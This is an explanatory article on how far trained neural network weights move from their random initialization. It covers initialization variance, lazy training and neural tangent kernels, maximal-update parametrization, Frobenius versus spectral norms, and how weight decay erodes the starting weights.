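# Learned structure and leftover initialization noise in trained neural network weights

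## What training adds to random starting weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A program first sets the weights at random, and training then adjusts them gradually until the network does its task well. Each finished weight is therefore its random starting value plus the total change made by training. Researchers who want to know how a trained network works would like to separate the two, because they need to explain the learned structure but perhaps not the leftover randomness. The amount of leftover randomness also bears on the more theoretical question of whether a large network can have a short explanation at all.

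### Weight matrices and how they start

Most networks consist of layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers x, such as the pixels of an image or the output of the layer below, and computes a new list, y = Wx + b. The weight matrix W is a table with one row for each output unit, or "neuron", and one column for each input. Each unit multiplies every input by the matching weight in its row, adds up the products, and then adds its own constant from the vector b, which usually starts at zero. The layer then applies a nonlinear function to y, very often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 units has 65,536 weights, which is small by current standards.

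Initialization gives the weights their first values, which must differ from unit to unit. If every weight in a layer started at the same value, and so did every weight in the next layer, the layer's units would all compute the same output, receive the same correction during training, and stay identical. The layer would in effect be a single neuron, however many units it has. The textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *Numerical Stability and Initialization* demonstrates this with a layer of 16 units. The corrections to any two units differ by 0.00 when the weights start at a constant, while random starting weights give each unit a different correction. Random numbers are the most direct way to break the symmetry, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), but whether training succeeds depends on their scale.

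The usual recipe draws each weight independently from a distribution with mean zero, either a bell curve or a uniform one, which leaves only the variance σ² to choose. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived the right value for ReLU networks. Each output is a sum of n products, one per input, so if the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs,

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] = n\,\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

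The inputs x are the previous layer's outputs after ReLU has set the negative ones to zero, so their mean square is half the variance of those outputs. Each layer therefore multiplies the variance of the signal by ½nσ². Over many layers, the signal shrinks or grows exponentially unless this factor is close to 1. Setting the factor to 1 gives σ² = 2/n, or a standard deviation of √(2/n). Nearly the same calculation applies to the correction signals that travel backward through the network during training.

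At width 256, Dive into Deep Learning computes that a standard deviation of 0.01 gives a factor of 0.0128 per layer, which multiplies the mean square of the backward signal by about 10⁻¹⁷ over nine layers. A standard deviation of 1 gives a factor of 128 and multiplies it by about 10¹⁹. The rule of He and colleagues sets the standard deviation to 0.088. The textbook trains a network with ten hidden layers to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. After ten passes through the data, accuracy is 10% with the 0.01 start, no better than guessing, and roughly 86% with the 0.088 start. He and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why some deep image networks of their day had stalled. In one with ten convolutional layers, all initialized with a standard deviation of 0.01, the signal travelling back from the tenth layer to the second arrived about 17,000 times weaker than under their rule.

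Other rules differ only in detail. According to the history in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021), LeCun and colleagues set the variance to 1/n in 1998, and Glorot and Bengio proposed 2/(n + m) in 2010, where m is the number of outputs. When a layer has about as many inputs as outputs, all of these rules make the size of a typical starting weight fall within a modest constant factor of 1/√n. Wider layers therefore have smaller individual starting weights, but many more of them.

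### Gradient descent and the update

Training needs a measure of how badly the network is doing, the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is a table of the same shape as W, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding weight increased. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance the other way:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_t}.$$

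The number η is the learning rate. Computing the gradient over the entire training set at each step would cost too much, so in practice the program estimates it from a small batch of examples, which it picks at random (stochastic gradient descent). Adding up all the steps gives

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W,$$

where W0 is the matrix of starting weights, W the trained matrix, and the update ΔW the sum of every change along the way.

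In a single layer, the gradient from one training example is the product of an error signal, which has one number per unit, and the input the layer received. Every step therefore adds multiples of inputs to the rows of the weight matrix W. Singh, in *what do neural network weights reliably learn?*, writes the finished weights as the initial weights plus a part that lies in the span of the inputs, meaning a combination of inputs the layer has seen. If a pixel is black, with value zero, in every training image, the gradient for each weight attached to it is an error signal times zero, so plain gradient descent leaves those weights at their random starting values. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks every weight by a small factor at each step, would shrink them too. The argument is less exact deeper in the network, because the inputs to a layer change as the layers below it learn.

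### Measuring the size of a matrix

To ask how much of W comes from W0, one needs a way to say how big a matrix is. Two measures are common, and they can give very different answers. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. Rearranging the entries doesn't change the norm.

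The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. Multiplying A by the vector (1, 1) gives (3, 9), which increases the length from √2 to √90, a factor of √45 ≈ 6.71. A stretches no other direction more. Multiplying A by the perpendicular vector (1, −1) gives (3, −1), a stretch of only √5 ≈ 2.24. These two factors are the singular values of A. Every matrix has such a set of perpendicular input directions, each with its own stretch factor, and sends them to perpendicular output directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 6.71. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, here √(45 + 5) = √50.

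The Frobenius and spectral norms are always close in a 2 by 2 matrix, but they can be far apart in a wide layer. A 256 by 256 matrix of independent random weights with standard deviation 0.088 has a Frobenius norm of about 22.6 but a spectral norm of only about 2.8, because its content is spread over 256 directions. An update with a single nonzero singular value of 2.8 stretches one direction by the most that the random matrix stretches any direction, yet its Frobenius norm is also 2.8, an eighth of the random matrix's. Judged by the Frobenius norm, the trained matrix would look almost unchanged, although training might have completely changed how the layer responds to the inputs that matter. A claim that most of a network's weights are "still random" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure used.

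### The claim that much of the content is noise

Claims that large parts of a network's weights stay random after training are common. *Random matrix theory analysis of neural network weight matrices*, a study of image-recognition networks, states in its abstract that "major parts of weights remain random" after training. A stronger claim is that these parts are left over from initialization because nothing in training required them to change. That doesn't follow from the weaker claim, because training could replace one set of random-looking numbers with another.

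Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a network's weights implement. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many weights take no part in that algorithm and may hide its structure. They would like to treat a trained network as a core algorithm plus noise that is not important to interpret. Their main reason is redundancy. In the attention heads of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models), two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so doubling the first and halving the second does not change what the network does. Such redundancy exists whatever the starting weights were, though the starting weights may well influence which of the equivalent settings the network ends up in.

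The claim is attractive because it could make explanations shorter. Suppose a trained 256 by 256 matrix were exactly one learned pattern plus independent random noise. Describing the pattern would take 256 numbers for the input it responds to and 256 for the output it produces, and describing the noise would take one more, its standard deviation. The full description would then need 513 numbers instead of 65,536. This shorter description works only if the network's behaviour depends on the noise's statistical properties and not on its particular values.

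Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of such explanations, want to establish this as a sound way of reasoning. Their post *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates it with the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits are zeros, but anyone who treats them as random will guess a tenth, and will revise the guess if a pattern turns up. Someone explaining a network heuristically would similarly assume that it has no structure beyond what has been pointed out. A proof can't rest on that assumption, because it must hold for every possibility it has not ruled out.

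An explanation of a trained network is not necessarily small. In a 2026 comment under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the explanation of a purely random network can be empty, but that for a structured network with a trillion parameters they hope for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters. Whether an explanation can be far shorter than the weights therefore depends on how much of the weights is learned structure, which is an empirical question.

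The essay *Dmitry's koan* dismisses as silly the idea that a sufficiently demanding interpretation would have to explain "every bit of noise accumulated over training". It argues that people only ever interpret a network at some chosen level of precision and can ignore detail below that level. This is reasonable for most interpretability work, but neglected details can add up, so a guarantee has to state how much harm they could do.

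### Three things that go by the name of noise

Much confusion in this area comes from using one word for different things.

Leftover initialization is the part of the trained weights inherited from W0. The weights attached to the always-black pixel are a pure case.

Training noise is random content that training itself puts into the weights. Start two copies of a network from the same W0, train them on the same data, and shuffle the batches differently. The finished weights will generally differ, and the difference can't come from the initialization, which was identical. (Some of it may not be noise in any harmless sense either, if the two copies have settled on different ways of doing the task.)

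Residue is whatever a given explanation fails to account for. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses "noise" in this sense, for components of a network that "defy mechanistic understanding". Residue need not be random. *Dmitry's koan* gives the example of a language model that has memorized a quotation from obscure fan fiction because a few dozen web pages repeat it. A sensible explanation of the model would leave the quotation out, so the weights that store it belong to the residue, even though training put them there and they serve a function. Residue also shrinks when someone finds a better explanation, even if no weight has changed, whereas the amount of leftover initialization depends on the network's history and not on anyone's understanding of it.

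### Why subtracting the starting weights is not enough

Subtracting the initial weights W0 from the trained weights W gives the change made during training, ΔW, but this is not enough to separate learned structure from leftover initialization noise. Sometimes the subtraction isn't even possible, because the developers of many open models don't publish training snapshots.

The equation W = W0 + ΔW is true by definition, so it holds even for a trained matrix that keeps no trace of its initialization. Suppose training drives a weight to 0.30 wherever it starts. If it starts at 0.05, its update is 0.25; if it starts at −0.07, its update is 0.37. The final weight doesn't depend on the starting value, but the update does, because it equals 0.30 minus the starting value. Subtracting W0 from such a weight therefore adds initialization noise.

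The update also contains noise, which comes from random batches and may come from subtler sources too. The January 2026 blog post *A tale of three theories* describes a system whose weights settle early in training into a coarse pattern resembling the up and down spins of a magnet. Competing constraints from the data make this pattern asymmetric and effectively random, and the pattern then causes fine random ripples in the weights. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, want to separate "real weights" from "interference weights", the spurious connections that arise when a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons. This interference is a by-product of learning, so subtracting the starting weights, W0, would not remove it.

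The last difficulty is that the network may be using W0. Gradient descent computes each correction for the current weights, including their random part. If a unit starts out slightly sensitive to vertical edges, later layers can learn to use that unit's output, and the finished network then depends on an accident of initialization. In *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018) created an extreme case by freezing most of the weights of image classifiers at their random starting values and training only the rest, so that the trained weights had to work with whatever signals the frozen ones produced. W0 is random in such a network, but the network relies on it, so subtracting W0 and keeping only ΔW would give a different network.

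## What theory says about how far weights must move

Plain gradient descent leaves the weights of an always-black pixel at their starting values, and the same is true of many combinations of first-layer weights. In symbols, one training input x changes the first layer's weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, x^\top,$$

where g lists the error signals, one per unit, and g xᵀ is the table whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢxⱼ. Take a direction v in the space of inputs that is perpendicular to x. Multiplying the change by v gives −ηg(x·v), which is zero. If v is perpendicular to every training input, then no step alters the layer's response to v, and Wv = W₀v at the end of training. This holds for any loss, any learning rate and any order of the batches, as long as nothing but the gradient changes the weights. All the individual weights may have moved, but the combination that v picks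 out has kept its starting value.

### Directions that training never touches

Pixels that are always blank are the simplest such directions. MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, has many because of how its makers prepared the images. According to the description at OpenML, a public repository of datasets, they scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and then placed its centre of mass at the centre of a 28 by 28 image. The box covers only 400 of the 784 pixels. Some of the other 384 occasionally contain ink, because centring by mass shifts the box from digit to digit. *Kaggle Digit Recognizer* (2013) reports that entrants in a digit-recognition contest noticed that many pixels seemed always to be zero and looked for them.

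Input normalization complicates the argument for always-blank pixels. *Sign Lock-In* (2026), a study of how starting weights persist, uses the usual MNIST normalization, which subtracts 0.1307 from every pixel and divides by 0.3081. A blank pixel then has the value −0.42 instead of zero, so its weights do receive corrections. But all always-blank pixels share that value, so a unit's weights for any two of them receive identical corrections, and the difference between the two weights stays at its starting value. With k always-blank pixels, each unit has k − 1 independent differences of this kind, so training can change its weights for those pixels in only one direction out of k.

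Small training sets leave far more directions untouched. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) trained networks on 200 photographs with 3,072 colour values each. Two hundred images span at most 200 directions, so 10,000 steps of gradient descent must have left the weights unchanged along at least 2,872 of the 3,072 input directions, although the networks fitted their training images almost perfectly.

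By construction, the training images have no component along these frozen directions, so the leftover initialization there has no effect on them. A new image usually does have such a component, and the layer multiplies it by the random starting weights. For example, a digit with a stray mark in a corner that was always blank during training would send random signals into the rest of the network, which could make its predictions worse.

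The same thing can happen in a language model. Its first layer takes a list with a 1 at the position of the current word fragment and zeros everywhere else. If a fragment never occurs in the training text, the weights attached to it get a zero correction at every step. (Many models reuse these weights in the output layer, where every fragment receives corrections, and then the argument fails.)

In deeper layers, a weight component is guaranteed to keep its initial value only if it is perpendicular to every input the layer receives during training, and those inputs change as training proceeds. This condition holds when a ReLU unit outputs zero for all examples throughout training, so the weights applied to its output never move. How far most other deeper weights move depends on the network's width and how its designers scale it.

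### Lazy training

Write θ for the list of all the network's weights, θ₀ for their starting values and f₀ for the function that the untrained network computes. For small changes in the weights, the output is close to

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(x) = f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0).$$

The gradient ∇f₀(x) holds one number per weight, the rate at which the output for x would change if that weight changed at the start of training. The approximation based on this gradient is linear in the weights but not in x, so it can still describe a complicated function of the input. It is accurate at the start of training for any smooth network. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call the less expected case, where it stays accurate until training stops, "lazy training".

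Wide networks can be lazy because many small coordinated changes add up. Suppose an output unit has n inputs of size about 1 and starting weights of size about 1/√n with random signs. The n products partly cancel, so their sum is about √n × 1/√n = 1. If every weight then shifts by a small amount δ, with the sign of each shift matching its input, the changes don't cancel and the output changes by about nδ. A shift of about 1/n per weight, which is 1/√n of its starting size, is therefore enough to change the output by about 1. With 100 inputs, each weight must move by about 10%, and with 10,000 inputs, by about 1%.

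In a network with hidden layers of width n, the matrix between two hidden layers has n² weights, and each typically moves less than a weight in the input or output matrix. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) prove in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the total distance the weights move stays bounded as the width grows, using a convention in which each trainable number starts at a size of about 1 and the network divides by √n. The starting Frobenius norm of a hidden matrix then grows in proportion to n, so its relative movement falls like 1/n. Input and output matrices have one side of fixed length, so their norm grows only like √n and their relative movement falls like 1/√n. Lee and colleagues observed both rates in networks with three hidden layers after 131,072 steps on 128 MNIST images.

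Earlier, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, had worked out what such training does to the network's function. The tangent kernel compares two inputs through their gradients:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

A small gradient step on example x′ changes the output for x by −ηK(x, x′) times the error on x′, where η is the learning rate and K is the neural tangent kernel. The kernel therefore determines how learning about one input carries over to another. In an ordinary network, it depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the kernel depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights, and stays constant throughout training.

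This is a case where a network's behaviour depends on the statistics of its starting weights and hardly at all on their particular values. The exception is the function f₀. If training minimizes the squared error on inputs X with targets Y, and runs until it converges, the analysis of Lee and colleagues gives

$$f(x) = K(x,X)K^{-1}Y \;+\; \big[f_0(x) - K(x,X)K^{-1}f_0(X)\big],$$

where K without arguments is the table of kernel values between training inputs. The first term is the same for every random start. The bracket is what remains of the initialization: it is exactly zero on the training inputs and generally nonzero elsewhere. Two infinitely wide networks with different starting weights would agree on the training set and disagree away from it, and the disagreement would be entirely leftover initialization.

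The particular random draw of starting weights matters more at finite width. The kernel of a network of width n differs from the infinite-width kernel by roughly 1/√n, while Lee and colleagues measured that training changed it by only about 1/n. They could therefore predict training better with the kernel computed from the actual starting weights than with the infinite-width formula. Nearly all of a lazy network's weight content is leftover initialization, but it can't be discarded, because the learned changes affect the network's output only in combination with the gradients at the starting weights θ₀.

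### Whether real networks are lazy

Essentially any smooth model, of any size, can be made to train lazily by scaling up its output. Chizat and colleagues multiplied a model's output by a constant α and proved that, over a fixed training time, its weights move by an amount proportional to 1/α, provided the output starts at zero. This happens because when the output is a thousand times more sensitive to the weights, they need to move only a thousandth as far. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, dividing the summed output by √m leads to lazy training at large m, but dividing by m does not. Usual initializations behave like division by √m, which is why laziness first looked like a consequence of width.

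Chizat and colleagues then tested whether lazy networks perform well. They trained widened versions of two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network both normally and lazily, with α set to ten million. VGG-11 reached 89.7% accuracy on new images when trained normally and 61.7% when lazy. ResNet-18 reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Both lazy networks also did worse than methods with fixed, unlearned features, which had reached 82% to 84% in earlier work.

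Part of this gap comes from optimization. The lazy networks classified only 55% to 61% of their own training images correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linear problem, in which the network learns extremely slowly along some directions. They also mention a specially designed linearized network that reached 77.4%, which is much better but still well short of normal training.

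Lee and colleagues, by contrast, trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and found that its outputs stayed close to those of its linear approximation. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may operate in this regime. However, they chose learning rates small enough for training to resemble a continuous flow, and they warned that some layers of modern networks may be far from linear. The two sets of experiments are compatible, because a large network can be lazy under certain training conditions even though the networks that perform well usually are not.

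### Feature learning in very wide networks

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) showed that very wide networks can avoid lazy training, so the biggest networks are not necessarily the ones whose starting weights change least. The paper classified the ways to scale each layer's multiplier, the variance of its starting weights, and the learning rate with width. Some choices make the network's signals grow without bound, and others leave its function unchanged by training. Every remaining choice has an infinite-width limit in which the network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

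The size of the output weights is the main obstacle to feature learning. Suppose they start at 1/√n, as usual, and training changes each of the n features feeding into them by about 1 in the direction that helps. The output then changes by about n × 1/√n = √n, which grows without bound as the network widens. To keep the output stable, each feature may change by only about 1/√n, and the network becomes lazy. If the output weights start at 1/n instead, changing every feature by about 1 changes the output by only about 1, so the features can change that much at any width.

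The maximal-update parametrization (μP) of Yang and Hu builds on this. It gives the output layer smaller starting weights and sets each layer's learning rate so that all weights move as much as they can without instability. In the version that Yang and colleagues tested, the learning rate of a hidden layer does not depend on its width n, whereas in the lazy parametrization it shrinks like 1/n. The standard parametrization is also lazy in the infinite-width limit, because its learning rate must shrink like 1/n to prevent a blow-up. Yang and Hu stress that this applies only in the limit, and that finite-width networks do learn features with the standard parametrization.

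They compared the kernel and feature-learning limits on Word2Vec, an early method that learns a list of numbers for each word from the words around it. The lists for American cities and states remained essentially random in the kernel limit, but separated into groups in the feature-learning limit.

In their theory, the output of any feature-learning limit of this kind is zero at the start, and the trained function is deterministic. Two infinitely wide networks with different random starting weights would therefore compute the same function after the same training. Their weight matrices would still contain different random values, but those individual values would not affect behaviour. This is only approximately true at finite width, and the result does not quantify how close a particular network comes.

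### One update measured in two norms

μP and lazy training differ in how much the weights change, but the Frobenius norm can hide the difference, as it did for the 256 by 256 matrix earlier. The effect is stronger at larger widths. Take a square matrix W₀ with 4,096 rows and columns, whose entries are independent and have variance 1/4096, or a standard deviation of 1/64. It has 4,096² entries, so its Frobenius norm is

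$$\|W_0\|_F \approx \sqrt{4096^2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4096}} = 64.$$

The spectral norm of W₀ is about σ(√n + √n) = (64 + 64)/64 = 2, by a standard result on random matrices. W₀ nevertheless leaves the length of a typical vector nearly unchanged.

Suppose training adds ΔW = 2uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1. This update has a single nonzero singular value, 2, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are both 2. The matrix has therefore moved by 2/64, or about 3%, of its starting Frobenius norm. The Frobenius norm itself rises by only 0.05%, from 64 to about √(64² + 2²) ≈ 64.03. A typical entry moves by 2/4096, which is also about 3% of its starting size of 1/64.

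When the input is v, the 16.8 million random starting weights together produce a random vector of length about 1, while the update produces a vector of length 2 in the direction u. A random input of length 1 has a component of only about 1/64 along v, so the update adds a vector of length about 0.03 to the starting matrix's output of length about 1. The Frobenius figure of 3% therefore accurately summarizes how the update affects inputs with no particular structure, but it understates the effect on the inputs that matter to training.

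Gradient descent produces exactly this kind of alignment. The update from one example is g hᵀ times a constant, where h is the layer's input, so the direction that it stretches is the input itself. Yang and colleagues turned this into a rule. For the features to keep a sensible size and also change substantially, the spectral norms of both the weight matrix and its update should scale like

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of outputs}}{\text{number of inputs}}}.$$

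In a square layer of width n, the spectral norms of the weight matrix and its update should both stay roughly constant as n grows, which μP achieves. The Frobenius norm of the initial matrix grows like √n, while that of a rank-one update does not grow. The update's Frobenius norm therefore shrinks toward zero relative to the initial matrix's, even when the network is learning features at full strength.

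Yang and colleagues checked this on networks with widths from 16 to 4,096, using the 200 photographs mentioned above. Under μP, the relative change in the features and the relative spectral change in the hidden matrix stayed about the same at every width, while the relative Frobenius change fell as width grew. Under the lazy parametrization, the feature and spectral changes both shrank as 1/√n, where n is the width. The common remark that weights "don't move" in wide networks is therefore true of lazy networks by either norm, but true of networks that learn features only by the Frobenius norm or the size of the entries.

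A real update is the sum of many steps on many examples, so it has more than one nonzero singular value. Its stable rank, the square of the Frobenius norm divided by the square of the spectral norm, roughly counts the directions it changes strongly. In a layer of width 300, Yang and colleagues found that the stable rank of a single gradient step stayed below 10, even for large batches, but the sum of thousands of steps may have a very different stable rank. In the example above, an update with 10 singular values of 2 would have a Frobenius norm of 6.3, about 10% of the starting matrix's. To match the starting norm of 64, it would need 1,024 such values, a quarter of all the directions in the layer. Measurements are needed to show whether long training runs come near that.

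The individual entries of the learned part look random even though it has low rank. In the infinite-width theory of Yang and Hu, the entries of each activation vector behave like independent random draws at every stage of training. An entry of g hᵀ is the product of two such numbers, so it looks like noise. The matrix is still structured, because two lists of 4,096 numbers determine all 16.8 million entries. Because g and h have passed through other layers' random starting weights, the directions that training adds to a matrix also depend on the initialization.

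### Which assumptions practical training breaks

The results hold under different conditions, and ordinary training violates some of them.

| Result | Conditions | Where practice differs |
|---|---|---|
| Input directions absent from the data keep their starting values | First layer, plain gradient steps, no weight decay | Most large models use adaptive optimizers with weight decay |
| Wide networks follow a fixed kernel (Jacot and colleagues; Lee and colleagues) | Width grows while the dataset stays fixed; learning rate below a threshold; squared loss in the main proof | Large datasets, high learning rates, classification losses |
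| A large output scale makes training lazy (Chizat and colleagues) | Output starts at zero; large multiplier | No such multiplier in normal training |
| Feature learning or a kernel, never both (Yang and Hu) | Number of steps stays fixed as width grows; smooth nonlinearity | Finite width and long training |
| Spectral condition (Yang and colleagues) | Batch size stays fixed as width grows; updates do not cancel each other or the existing weights | Very large batches, weight decay |

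Weight decay is the strongest objection to claims that trained weights retain their initialization. A lazy network has to stay near its starting weights, but weight decay keeps pulling them toward zero. Even weights that receive no gradient shrink at a steady rate.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, so the update is no longer a combination of the layer's inputs and can change the weights in directions perpendicular to the data. Weights connected to a pixel that is always exactly zero still receive no gradient update, since a gradient of zero stays zero after rescaling. The large-width results are less affected. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends both the kernel limit and the maximal-update limit to adaptive optimizers, and Yang and colleagues argue that the updates remain aligned with the layer's inputs.

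The length of training matters because small departures from the linear approximation accumulate. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between a network and its linear approximation by a quantity that grows with the square of the number of steps. If the constants in their estimate are near 1, the bound for a network with 4,096 hidden units in one layer exceeds the initial error after about six steps. The network may well stay lazy for longer, but the bound no longer guarantees it. The theorem of Lee and colleagues has no time limit, but it requires a sufficiently large width and a kernel that can distinguish all the training examples. They also saw the approximation deteriorate late in training with the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classifiers and language models, because some outputs grow indefinitely. High learning rates speed up the departure. Yang and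 Hu cite a toy model in which a large learning rate takes the network out of the kernel regime after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the width, so even a very wide network would leave it fairly soon.

Traces of the initialization can remain even when these assumptions fail. The MNIST network in *Sign Lock-In* has hidden layers of only 256 units and was trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. After 2,000 steps, most of its weights had no recorded sign change. This is much weaker than the exact preservation that holds for blank pixels, because a weight can keep its sign while its size changes completely. The result also comes from a short run on an easy task.

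## How far weights move in practice and how fast they forget their start

The theory predicts how movement scales with width, but not how far the weights of a particular trained network have moved. The simplest measure of this is the distance from initialization, the Frobenius norm of the update ΔW over all layers together.

### Distance and width

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured this distance in networks with four hidden layers of equal width, trained on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Weights usually move further the longer a network trains, so a fair comparison between widths requires a common stopping point. In the MNIST runs, Nagarajan and Kolter stopped training once the network classified at least 99% of the training images with a margin of 10, meaning the output for the correct class exceeded every other output by at least 10.

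Over most of the range of widths, the distance from initialization stayed constant or fell as the networks became wider. At very large widths it sometimes rose slightly, roughly with the logarithm of the width. The norm of the starting weights, by contrast, grows with width. Under the initialization that Nagarajan and Kolter used, a hidden matrix of width H has a Frobenius norm of about √H, which is 16 at width 256 and 32 at width 1,024. If training moves the weights the same distance at both widths, the update is half as large relative to the starting matrix in the wider network.

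This doesn't show that the wide networks were lazy, because an update of fixed Frobenius norm can completely change how a hidden layer responds to its training inputs, as in the earlier example of width 4,096.

How far the weights move also depends on the task. When Nagarajan and Kolter replaced some of the labels with random ones, the weights moved further, and the effect was stronger with more training images. Memorizing arbitrary labels apparently takes more movement than learning to recognize digits.

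### Why generalization bounds measure from the starting weights

Nagarajan and Kolter were interested in distance from initialization because of generalization bounds, which limit how much a network's error on new data can exceed its error on the training data. The proof of such a bound typically considers every network that training could have produced, and the bound weakens as that set grows.

If the proof limits the set by the total norm of the weights, the set must be very large for a wide network. A network with four hidden layers has five weight matrices, and three of them connect one hidden layer to the next. Before training, the squared Frobenius norm of each of these three grows in proportion to the width H, so the product of the squared norms grows like H³, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Yet an untrained network has not fitted anything, so its errors on the training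 data and on new data differ only by sampling error, which shrinks like 1/√m with m training examples, whatever the width. A bound based on total norm therefore gets worse with width just because of the random initial weights.

Measuring distance from the starting weights, W0, avoids this. The program picks W0 before it reads any data, so a proof can treat W0 as fixed and consider only networks within some distance of it. For linear networks, Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the capacity of this set does not depend on width, apart from logarithmic factors. For ReLU networks, replacing total norm with distance improves existing bounds by a factor of about √H, though some dependence on width remains. These proofs don't require removing or explaining the leftover initialization, but the guarantee applies only to someone who knows W0.

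### Distance and the amount of data

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter found that the distance grows with the amount of training data. They trained networks with five layers and a width of 1,024 on MNIST, using a learning rate of 0.1, one image per step and the same stopping rule as before. With m training images, the distance grew at least as fast as m^0.4, while the error on new images fell like m^−0.43. Ten times as much data therefore increased the distance by a factor of at least 2.5 and reduced the error to about 37% of its earlier value.

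This is bad for the bounds. One that they tested has the form

$$\text{gap} \;\lesssim\; \frac{B\,d\sqrt{h}}{\gamma\sqrt{m}}\;\prod_{k=1}^{d}\|W_k\|_2\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\|W_k-W_{0,k}\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_2^2}}\,,$$

where d is the number of layers, h the width, γ the margin, B the length of the longest input, and W₀,ₖ the starting matrix of layer k. The √m in the denominator should make the bound shrink as data accumulates. But the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, and the distance grew as well. The bounds they evaluated rose at least as fast as m^0.68, so ten times the data made them nearly five times worse while the network itself improved. With larger batches the bounds behaved better, and Nagarajan and Kolter note that their results do not rule out success with weight decay.

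They also trained networks from the same starting weights, W0, on two separately drawn training sets. The distance between the two trained networks grew with m in a similar way. W0 cancels out of that comparison, so at least part of the extra movement was specific to the sampled images rather than to digits in general.

All of these numbers come from small image networks, so extrapolating the exponents to language models would be unwise. The direction of the effect still suggests that weights move further from their initial values when networks are trained on much more data, even without weight decay.

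### What weight decay leaves of W0

Measuring how far a language model's weights have moved requires a snapshot from before the first training step. The Pythia developers publish one, but many others don't. The training recipe still allows a rough estimate without one, because large models are usually trained with weight decay.

In AdamW, this shrinkage is "decoupled", meaning that it is separate from Adam's rescaling of the gradients. One step is

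$$W_{t+1} = (1-\lambda\eta_t)\,W_t - \eta_t\,u_t ,$$

where λ is the weight decay, ηₜ the learning rate at step t, and uₜ the rescaled gradient. Applying this rule T times gives

$$W_T = \Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-\lambda\eta_t)\Big]W_0 \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\Big[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(1-\lambda\eta_s)\Big]u_t .$$

The first bracket is the share of W0 that decay leaves in the trained weights. Each λη is tiny, so 1 − λη is very nearly e^(−λη), and

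$$\text{share of } W_0 \text{ left} \;\approx\; \exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_{t}\eta_t\Big).$$

With weight decay λ = 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.00015, the learning rates add up to 15 after 100,000 steps, and the share of W0 that remains is e^(−1.5), or 22%. After a million steps it is e^(−15), about 3 parts in 10 million. The share halves roughly every 46,000 steps. Because the Frobenius norm adds up squares, when W0 has shrunk to 22% of its original size, its squared norm is only 5% of the original.

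The calculation covers only the effect of decay. The updates can also reinforce W0 or cancel part of it, as they did for the weight that training drives to 0.30 from any starting value.

Decay also makes distance harder to interpret. If every uₜ were zero, the network would learn nothing, but over those 100,000 steps decay alone would still move its weights away from their starting values by 78% of their starting norm.

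The training recipe in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) shows how much the remaining share of W0 depends on weight decay and the number of tokens per step. They trained language models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, or word fragments, of web text. Their standard setting used a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1, and they also tried decays of 0.01 and zero. If the decay was decoupled, each step processed a million tokens, and the learning rate averaged half its stated value, then training took 100,000 steps, λΣη was 2.5, and the standard setting left 8% of W0. Under the same assumptions, a decay of 0.01 would leave 78%, and no decay would leave 100%. If each step instead processed four million tokens, training would take only 25,000 steps, and the standard setting would leave 54%.

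Suzuki and colleagues report that the models scored almost identically on standard tests, even though, if the assumptions are roughly right, they had very different amounts of leftover initialization.

### Random-looking weights without any initialization

After a million steps of the first recipe, the original random numbers are gone. If the matrix still looks random, most of that randomness must have entered during training.

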